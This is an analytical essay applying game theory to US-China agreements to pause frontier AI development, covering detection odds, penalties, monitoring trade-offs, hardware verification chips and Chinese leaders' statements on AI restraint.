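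The prisoner's dilemma is easier to defend as a model of companies than of states. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will find it privately rational to deploy AI systems whose work nobody has properly checked, because the firm keeps the gains while society carries much of the risk. They want liability rules so that reckless firms do not outcompete careful ones. A government can impose such rules on firms, but no authority can impose them on Washington and Beijing. However, a firm can push most of the damage onto others much more easily than a state of a billion people can, so a state has more reason to hold back for its own sake.

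#### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address people who already favour a race to build superintelligence. They grant two of these people's assumptions: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about survival. They then argue that a race under those conditions is extremely dangerous. A rival might attack if it saw that its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. Progress fast enough to be decisive would also be the hardest to control. And the few people in charge of the system would gain overwhelming power over their own country as well as others.

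Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that a state sure of the other's restraint would not build superintelligence. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being raced against, if one reads the second player's payoff first in each cell of their table. With those numbers, a state should comply if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to be complying. They therefore say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But the threshold is this low because of the large gap between 10 and 2, which they chose for illustration.

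In another of their examples, which is less favourable to a treaty, Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of China building it if Washington holds back. Washington regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would reverse that choice only if it cut the chance of a Chinese programme to below 10 per cent. Verification that halved the chance would leave Washington undecided.

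The case for a trust dilemma also weakens when cheating is undetectable. One of the three dangers, a preventive attack, threatens only a programme that the rival has noticed. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, and they may be right, but someone who accepts premise 1 can disregard this danger. The concentration of power might deter a democracy more than a one-party state, though party leaders could also fear whichever official or engineer controlled the system. Loss of control is then the main deterrent, so the dispute depends again on *c* and *L*. Deterring a state that wanted dominance for its own sake, and not only safety from others, would require a still higher *c*.

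#### Leaders and laggards

The simple model treats the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Each state races or pauses. If the winner has been racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure that the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner has been pausing, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, and the other parameters are:

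- the capability gap, which is how far the leader is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of catastrophe, which may be many times the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which makes a given lead less decisive.

These produce four regions. In "preemption" both states race. In "trust" it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, which makes it an assurance game. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "safe harmony" both pause. The table applies the boundary formulas from the paper's appendix to a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty, first for two equal states and then for a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

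| Region | Cost of catastrophe, equal states | Cost of catastrophe, clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust: both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion: only the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

If the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.6 times the value of a safe win, equal states thus no longer want to cheat on a partner that pauses. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty halves this threshold to about 0.8. A state that is clearly behind keeps racing unless the harm reaches 3.6 times the value of a safe win, because pausing leaves it little hope of winning. Such a state therefore has the stronger motive to cheat, and this is the version of premise 2 that should worry an American who believes China is behind.

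In the subversion region, though, the leader pauses knowing that the laggard is racing. It can still reach superintelligence first, because a pausing state in the model keeps working towards it, slowly and with perfect safety. The clear leader wins about 62 per cent of the time even when it pauses and the laggard races. An agreement that stopped frontier work would give a complying state no such chance. Roussel and colleagues have therefore modelled something closer to careful development than to a moratorium, which understates what a state would give up by pausing under such an agreement.

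They also assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states, and they leave differing beliefs about this to future work. They are right that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest, but to show that it would serve Beijing's or Washington's, they would need each government's own estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be.

### An experiment with strangers

People do not always choose the option with the highest payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

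In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

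Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people facing a 90 per cent maximum would be more careful than people facing 60 per cent, but they were not. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict how they would play.

The opponent's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. In the simpler of the statistical models, the odds of playing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest models, players who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe when both had just played Safe, but the result was statistically significant only if the researchers also accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe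 against a Safe opponent, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The experiment seems at first to count against the assurance game. Suppose each player in the 60 per cent group had to choose Safe or Unsafe once and keep to it, in a race of average length (nine rounds). Against a Safe opponent, playing Safe would be worth 59 units and playing Unsafe 48.6. Against an Unsafe opponent, playing Safe would be worth 5.4 units and playing Unsafe 27.2. These payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game, yet most choices were Unsafe.

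But the players could mix their moves, and a little cheating could greatly raise their expected winnings. A single Unsafe round out of nine was enough to win the whole prize against an opponent who always played Safe. Even in the harshest group, it carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. A state that would never launch a full secret programme might still run a small one if it thought this would be enough to come out ahead and would add little to the danger.

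The experiment is weaker evidence about hidden cheating between states. The players had made no agreement to break, and each saw the other's move after every round. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the case for an assurance game depends on a catastrophe harming both sides. Participants also played for £2 and had at most two minutes for each decision, while governments deliberate for longer. The finding most likely to carry over to states is how players responded to an opponent's last move, and it concerns what happens after a violation is discovered.

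### What a lead of months would buy

The analysis so far has taken *V* as given. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that advocates of racing have thought about what *V* consists of. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races* he supposes that the United States builds artificial general intelligence a year or two before China, and asks "Then what?" China would now know that it could be done and would have an example to imitate or steal, so it would hurry to build its own. The United States would have about a year to make its lead permanent.

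Gwern considers several options for the United States. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or sell China access to American systems. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth. He doubts that a government would choose any of the drastic options. As a precedent, he cites the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann urged a strike on Moscow that might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but the strike was never going to happen. Gwern thinks that leaving the plan to the AI does not help if the government is unwilling to carry out the only plans that would work.

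The same question applies to a secret Chinese programme. If Beijing would not use its lead to disarm the United States, cheating would gain it a period of commercial and military superiority, and *V* is modest. With *L* at 90, reducing *V* from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold from 10 per cent to about 1. But Gwern's argument is less comforting when the loser has been keeping an agreement. He assumes that the state behind can catch up in about a year, whereas a state that had stopped frontier work would start from further back, and each extra month of undetected cheating would widen the gap.

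The hawkish answer is that superintelligence is unlike any earlier weapon. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Goldstein and Salib call the race misguided in Lawfare, but they accept that winning it might bring unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States must stay ahead, makes the milder claim that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. That is a reason to want to lead, but a much smaller gain than permanent dominance.

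According to Katzke and Futerman, a lead of months is decisive only if the jump in military capability is too abrupt for the other side to keep pace and also removes its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither condition is absurd. If AI systems take over AI research, the leading state might pull further ahead every week. But finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher is a different problem, and the leading state would have to be nearly certain it had disarmed a nuclear power before relying on that, since even 95 per cent certainty would still require some caution.

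If progress is fast enough to make a few months decisive, as the hawkish answer assumes, developers have only those months to find out whether they can control what they are building, so *c* rises along with *V*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 90 and that under gradual progress *V* is 5 and *c* is 3 per cent. The threshold is 5.3 per cent, so cheating is worthwhile. Under explosive progress, *V* might be 30 and *c* 30 per cent. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, because *c* exceeds the threshold even though the threshold has risen to 25 per cent.

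A hawk can reply that the two need not rise together. A state well ahead of everyone else could use part of its lead to work on safety, and a lone cheater would be better placed to do so than either state in an open race. But it would have to do that work in secret too, with fewer people and no outside critics to catch its mistakes.

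## How detection odds, penalties and future dealings change the incentive

The payoffs so far have not included any chance that cheating is discovered. When there is such a chance, a state has to weigh what it gains if it goes undetected against what it loses if the other side finds out.

A state that cheats gains G if the other side does not discover it in time to respond and loses K if the other side does, both measured against what the state would get by complying. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pK on average, which is positive only if p is below G/(G + K). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, the state gains on average by cheating unless the chance of timely discovery is at least 67 per cent. If the loss is 40, a 20 per cent chance is enough to deter.

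Even a low chance of detection can therefore deter a rival that expects a heavy penalty. Shlomit Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman instead wants an AI pact to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the rational choice. The rival acts on its own estimate of p, the chance of being caught, so a government that overrates its skill at hiding things will cheat where a more realistic one would not.

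A cheater that is caught can lose a lot even if nobody punishes it, because the honest party can resume its own AI work. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a cheater gains 5 if it escapes notice and loses 4.5 if discovery restarts an even race, so a 53 per cent chance of discovery would deter it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a lower figure from a model of a pause between a leader and a follower. In that model, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, and a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control.

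The threat to resume work also has to be believable. It is not believable in a game of chicken, where each side does better to hold back if the other races. In Gan's example, an honest party that discovers cheating restarts because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. Gan assumes that a race between two parties carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were above 53 per cent and nothing else changed, the honest party would do better to wait.

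Deterring a rival also takes less monitoring than protecting against one that cheats anyway. At Gan's threshold, a rival that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. A government confident that its rival calculates in this way might settle for deterrence, but one that doubted it would probably want the extra monitoring.

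### When the two sides keep dealing with each other

Under a lasting agreement, a state faces the choice in every round. Suppose a cheater collects T each round until the other side discovers the cheating, after which both race and get P each round. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. A patient government that expects the relationship to last has a d close to 1.

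Each round of cheating brings an extra T − R at once. With a chance q of discovery per round, it also risks the loss of R − P in every later round, and that stream of losses is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

Suppose a party gets 5 in a round when it cheats and the other complies (T), 3 when both comply (R) and 1 when both cheat (P), and that discovery ends compliance for good. Let d be the value of the next round relative to the current one. If d is 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of discovery per round is enough to deter cheating. If d is 0.6, the chance must be at least 67 per cent. If d is below 0.5, even certain discovery does not deter cheating, because the gain from the first round exceeds all the later losses.

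A leader who faces losing office or expects the agreement to collapse anyway may have a low d. An agreement with a known end date has a similar weakness, because a state that cheats in the final round has no later rounds to lose.

### If a successful cheat wins for good

The strongest objection to all this is that there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay, argues that superintelligence is an "absorbing" state, meaning one that ends the game. The first country to build it could win without becoming all-powerful, by reaching a level from which it improves faster than its rivals can follow, until they give up competing. Nobody could then punish it.

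The essay contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Owning a bomb does not win a war, and a state that used one would face retaliation within minutes. But a forbidden AI programme might look like ordinary research, or even safety research, until it crossed the decisive level, so the violation could become apparent only as the cheater won.

The simplest way to represent the possibility that somebody wins for good is to lower d, the weight a state gives the next round. Suppose d would be 0.9 if the next round were sure to come. If there is a one-in-three chance each round that somebody wins for good, d falls to 0.6, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to 67 per cent. Once the chance of a permanent win passes 44 per cent, even certain detection is not enough.

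That calculation is crude, because it ignores the value of winning and lets the game end even if both sides comply. Suppose instead that only a cheater who has escaped discovery can win, with a chance h each round, and that victory is worth W in every later round. The detection needed per round becomes:

q ≥ ((T − R)(1 − d) + dh(W − R)) / (d(R − P + h(W − R)))

With d at 0.9 and W at 20, the results are:

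| Chance per round that an undiscovered cheater wins for good | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 91% |

A small chance of final victory more than triples the probability of detection needed to deter cheating. Occasional inspections that would sustain an agreement in an ordinary arms race could therefore be too few here. Detection can still work in principle if discovery stops the cheater before it wins.

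The essay overstates its case when it claims that cooperation requires some chance of the game continuing forever. A game with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round is certain to end eventually, but players can still sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is high enough. The essay is more convincing when it notes that here a player chooses to end the game and gets the prize for doing so, which is why the required chance of detection rises so steeply in the table.

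It also argues that a government cannot know the odds that its rival will cheat, so it should choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. At worst, a state that pauses might regret permanent subordination, while a state that cheats might regret only sanctions or a military strike. A reader replied that the AI systems themselves might win, in which case the cheater would lose too. The worst regret from cheating would then be having caused a catastrophe, and the rule would no longer clearly favour cheating.

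The author accepted that the prize would then be a gamble but answered that a pause leaves development to the most reckless states, which worry least about that gamble. The reader had already conceded that, as researchers learn to build such systems safely, the danger that deters cheating fades, so the temptation returns towards the end of a successful pause.

#### How fast the cheater would have to be

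The objection depends on the cheater winning before the other side discovers the programme and responds. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the cheater, discovery means a loss of 100, and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent each month. Cheating then has a positive expected value only if the programme can finish within 13 months. If the loss is only 10, the programme can take almost four years.

A follower that cheats must first catch up, which may take longer than its lag suggests. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's work and it gradually runs out of things to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind without American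 laboratories to follow.

A country that overtakes the leader by cheating may also lose its lead. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A secret programme would need some way to use its temporary lead before then. Gan took several of the scenario's main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the scenario shows what could follow from those judgements and is not a forecast of what China would do.

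A country that cheats while already ahead in AI doesn't have to catch up first. While the United States leads, the final-victory objection therefore applies more strongly to secret American work than to secret Chinese work, and China has more reason to fear that one undetected violation would be decisive.

### What the first cheater keeps after discovery

The risk of being caught deters a cheater much less if it keeps its head start. In the earlier example, cheating gains 5 and a restarted race leaves the cheater 4.5 worse off. If its secret work has given it a 70 per cent chance of winning that race, being caught leaves it only 0.7 worse off, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 53 to 88 per cent.

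Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare agreements by how much they give the first side to defect. They study a proposed security processor, built into AI chips, that could prove to outsiders what the chips had been doing. In their model, continued restraint is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement is stable if

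U × (1 − c) × w < 1

where U is the value of winning, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning the race. With U at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, cheating pays only if w is above 74 per cent. Faster detection brings w closer to an even chance. If winning is worth twice as much as restraint, though, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and a modest head start is enough to make cheating pay.

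Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is, since most states would prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI. A slip in their paper makes the agreement look less stable. They say cheating is never worthwhile once c exceeds 1/U, which is 67 per cent when U is 1.5, but the correct threshold from their inequality is 1 − 1/U, or 33 per cent.

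They compare two ways of using the processor. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they are doing, and governments respond to violations by other means. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips do not run forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from all or most parties.

Aarne and Petrie expect verification-based agreements to be more stable than ruleset-based ones in most circumstances. A government cannot simply decide to ignore a ruleset that locks its chips. But if one government secretly got around the locks, its rival's chips would still be locked when the cheating was discovered, and the cheater would extend its lead while the rival unlocked them. Under a verification-based agreement, the rival could resume work at once.

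They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a very short time, perhaps hours, would bring decisive victory. Reports would then arrive too late, and only a lock would help. They do not think this is plausible at present. They also admit that a verification-based agreement would leave something like the "dry tinder" Davidson sees in Plan A, so the freedom to respond quickly, which deters cheating, would also make a breakdown more dangerous.

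### Penalties that need no courtroom proof

A government that suspects cheating can do more than resume its own AI work. It can also restrict exports or raise tariffs, and it rarely needs evidence that would satisfy a judge. The American chip rule of November 16 requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Washington justified the rule by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which falls well short of proof.

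Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. They propose this threat only as a way to reach an agreement, but Washington could use the same kind of pressure to punish violations after signing.

Sabotage would be a harsher penalty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which China would disable an American attempt to build superintelligence rather than be disempowered by it, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. But a state cannot sabotage a programme it has not found, which limits sabotage as a penalty for hidden cheating.

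Beijing has reasons to doubt American economic threats. In 2025 the Trump administration refrained from answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting a trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). It had agreed to the truce after Chinese retaliation in the trade war proved effective. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

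NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, says that Washington is typically "loath" to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. If that is right, an agreement might make officials less willing to punish violations, because they would have a negotiating process to protect.

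The same dependence makes a breach costly for China. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a broad economic separation would cost American firms more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, but he adds that Xi needs foreign trade and investment to keep the Chinese economy growing. Each government could hurt the other badly but would also hurt itself. China's threats may even be more believable than Washington's because its retaliation in 2025 succeeded, which matters if the United States is the one tempted to cheat.

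Existing sanctions create another difficulty, because Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as torn between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of export controls. Relaxing some controls as part of an agreement would give Beijing something to lose, but it would also leave Beijing with more chips if it cheated. Trade benefits unrelated to computing would avoid that problem, but they might deter a government that wanted a commercial advantage and not one that expected to win permanent dominance.

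### Monitoring that exposes too much

If penalties are doubtful, negotiators might try to raise the chance of detection instead. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this often fails. Monitoring has to make a state's weapons programme visible enough to reassure the other side, without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. They consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. Their main results still hold when they extend their model in an online appendix to allow both sides to arm.

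Inspections are dangerous because of what else inspectors can learn. Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, summarizing Vaynman's work, says the information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. An inspector checking a Chinese data centre for forbidden training might learn what the military uses the models for and which buildings to strike in a war, as well as trade secrets.

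There may be no level of monitoring that satisfies both sides. In Gan's model, each government pays for monitoring and accepts it only if it costs less than the government gains from cooperation. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the first day. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. If a government feared exposure as much as it disliked the expense, that fear would have the same effect as doubling the cost, even if the government spent no more money.

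The security processor that Aarne and Petrie describe is partly meant to avoid this trade-off. But both governments would have to trust its design, and a hidden flaw could benefit anyone who knew about it.

Some arms agreements rely on intrusive verification and others on minimal transparency, a difference Vaynman examines in a later book. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader taking power, can make agreement possible.

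### What weak monitoring can support

Weak monitoring can still sustain an AI agreement if cheating brings a limited gain and takes long enough for the other side to notice and respond. But the agreement may not last. In Gan's scenario, both sides keep accumulating chips during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Deterring a secret programme therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months. Limiting the supply of new chips would address the cause of the faster catch-up.

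A short enough pause would keep the leader ahead even without monitoring. If catching up takes 12 months, a follower that cheats throughout a nine-month pause will still be behind when it ends. A short pause doesn't protect the follower, because a leader that cheats pulls further ahead from the start. Renewing the pause for another nine months would be much riskier for the leader, because a follower that had cheated throughout the first pause would need only three more months to catch up.

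## What the rival is assumed to want

Premise 3 is that the rival is inclined to cheat. Detection and penalties matter only if this is true. Critics believe it for three different reasons, which they often treat as one.

Some proponents think the rival government habitually breaks its word, or wants dominance so badly that no bargain could satisfy it. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, came close to this view in Senate testimony in December 2025, when he said that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States, but "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies (Chhabra 2025). People who hold this view conclude that reassuring such a government is useless, and that Washington should sign only what it can check and enforce, or wait for different leaders in Beijing.

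Others argue that any state that could win a decisive advantage in secret would do so, whoever governed it. The remedy would then be to make discovery more likely or the prize smaller. But this argument applies equally to the United States. If both governments would cheat, neither can exploit the other's honesty, and the agreement produces two secret programmes. That might be worse than an open race, because hidden work gets less outside criticism, but it would not slow down "exactly one country", as Dossier claims the agreement would. A critic of the agreement can answer that an American programme would leak to Congress or the press and a Chinese one would not. That may be true, but it is a claim about what each side can hide, so it belongs under premise 1.

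In the remaining argument, a government cheats only because it fears that its partner will, as in the assurance game. The remedy is to reassure the rival, partly by letting it see that one is complying. Accusations can make matters worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American officials have helped to create the race they fear by treating the first country to reach artificial general intelligence as the permanent winner and restricting China's access to chips on that basis.

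If a government mistakes a frightened rival for an ambitious one, its threats may push the rival into cheating. If it makes the opposite mistake, its concessions help the rival win.

### How sure the honest party needs to be

Suppose a state intends to keep whatever it signs, and both sides will race if there is no agreement. Let mutual restraint be worth 3 (R), mutual racing 1 (P), and complying while the other cheats 0 (S). If *t* is the chance that the partner is honest, signing is worth *t*R + (1 − *t*)S on average, and refusing is worth P. Signing is better if

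*t* > (P − S)/(R − S)

which is one third with these payoffs.

With these numbers, a critic who calls the agreement worthless is therefore claiming that the rival is at least two-thirds likely to cheat, and should say why. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic's policy papers on related grounds, for unfounded confidence and for ignoring contrary evidence. Supporters of an agreement should also explain why they think the chance of an honest partner is above a third.

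The confidence an honest party needs in its partner depends on the stakes. If being cheated meant permanent subordination, worth −10 instead of 0, it would need to be 85 per cent sure that its partner would comply. If it had an even chance of discovering the cheating in time to resume the race, the original threshold of one third would fall to 20 per cent. In the earlier model of a prize and a shared catastrophe, the required confidence is 68 per cent when the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and 31 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent. Someone can therefore consistently demand near certainty if they think defeat would be permanent and loss of control unlikely, but not if they take loss of control seriously.

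Fear can reduce the chance of compliance below the threshold for signing, even if neither side's aims change. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would cheat regardless, and that otherwise Beijing would comply only if it trusted Washington. If Beijing is 80 per cent likely to trust Washington, the chance that it complies is 56 per cent, and Washington should sign. If Beijing is only 40 per cent likely to trust Washington, the chance falls to 28 per cent, and Washington should not sign.

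### Telling a frightened state from an ambitious one

Political scientists have long separated states that want security from states that want to expand. Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" explains why the two are hard to tell apart. Much of what a state does to protect itself also makes its neighbours less safe, so a frightened state and an aggressive one can arm in the same way. Jervis thought the danger greatest when attacking is easier than defending and others cannot distinguish the means of attack from those of defence. Frontier AI may well meet both conditions. Many people in the field expect the first mover to have a large advantage, and the same data centre can serve hospitals, defend networks or train a system to attack them.

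Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), calls a state "greedy" if it would accept losses and risks to expand even if it were secure. A state that wants only security may also try to expand if it feels threatened enough. Aggressive behaviour is therefore weak evidence of greed, and a government deciding how to respond should consider how its own conduct looks to the other side.

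Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a trustworthy state can prove itself through gestures that would require a state with bad intentions to give up too much. Words aren't enough, because an untrustworthy state can say the same things. One of Kydd's main cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack the West would have needed those divisions.

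A large sacrifice does not by itself make a gesture convincing. Suppose each state gets 1 if both race, 3 if both comply, and 5 if it cheats while its partner complies. If the partner will race unless it is persuaded, winning its trust raises an honest state's payoff by 2 and a cheater's by 4. A gesture that lowered either state's payoff by 3 would therefore deter the honest state but not the cheater. A useful gesture has to hurt the cheater much more than the honest state, which means giving up something that secret work would need.

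Beijing could let foreign inspectors count the output of its chip factories before any treaty required it. Washington could let Chinese inspectors confirm that large government computing sites were not training frontier models. A state planning a secret programme would have much more to lose from either step. But both steps would also expose other secrets, so an honest government might refuse too, and a refusal would be weak evidence of a plan to cheat.

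Chinese companies publish their best models, but this is ambiguous evidence of what China wants. A state that wanted a secret monopoly would be unlikely to want its companies to give them away. But in *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to win the competition by using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Free models would fit that plan well.

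### What Beijing has said about slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of frontier development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

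Guo did not say whether China would accept a mutual slowdown. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that he was asked about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. His answer addressed Amodei's claim. It is evidence that Beijing resents being described as a threat, but very little evidence about whether it would sign or keep an agreement.

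The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was harsher. Its editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, said Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and uphold American "monopolistic hegemony". But it also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even a paper hostile to the proposal treated loss of control as a real danger, or at least as a useful argument. An editorial is, however, a weaker guide to policy than a ministry's statement.

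Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article the same weekend in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. He was addressing Chinese officials, which makes the article more informative than a reply to foreign reporters. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to mobilise national resources for a "systemic leap" in its capabilities. He also calls security "the baseline requirement".

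Most of the dangers Chen worries about come from hostile people. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he put "public-opinion wars" waged with fake text and images at the top of his list. He also warned of foreign espionage and of AI that finds and exploits flaws in software. These fears give Beijing a reason to control AI at home and to keep up with the United States, but much less reason to stop frontier work than a fear of losing control of the systems themselves would.

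Reports disagree about whether Chen was answering the slowdown call. The Insider, relaying the Washington Post, says he linked the call directly to American export controls. Bloomberg found no mention of the call in his article and no sign that he had coordinated the timing. In the passage The Insider quotes, Chen complains about countries that restrict access to technology in the name of national security but does not mention a slowdown. Bloomberg's reading seems better, so the article should not be counted as a Chinese rejection of restraint.

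Xi Jinping's public statements are more encouraging. At the White House on September 24, he said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI development is "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He repeated the point in Shenzhen and asked for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

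Xi committed China to talks but did not mention a pause or a cap. A leader who intended to cheat could have said the same things. His statements do show that loss of control is an acceptable subject among China's top leaders, and an agreement would require that.

The Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin have gone further. In April 2026 they met the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others in London, according to Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR (2026). The participants signed a statement urging governments to act together against AI cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse. They were mainly concerned with what criminals and terrorists might do, and Yao and Zhang do not speak for the Chinese state.

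### Whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence

The argument about hidden cheating usually assumes that the rival badly wants what the agreement forbids, but Chinese planning documents put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which Cowhig summarises, covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Balavadze writes in *China's AI Strategy* (2026) that Beijing wants AI to be as widespread as electricity by 2030. Chen recommends an "application-oriented approach".

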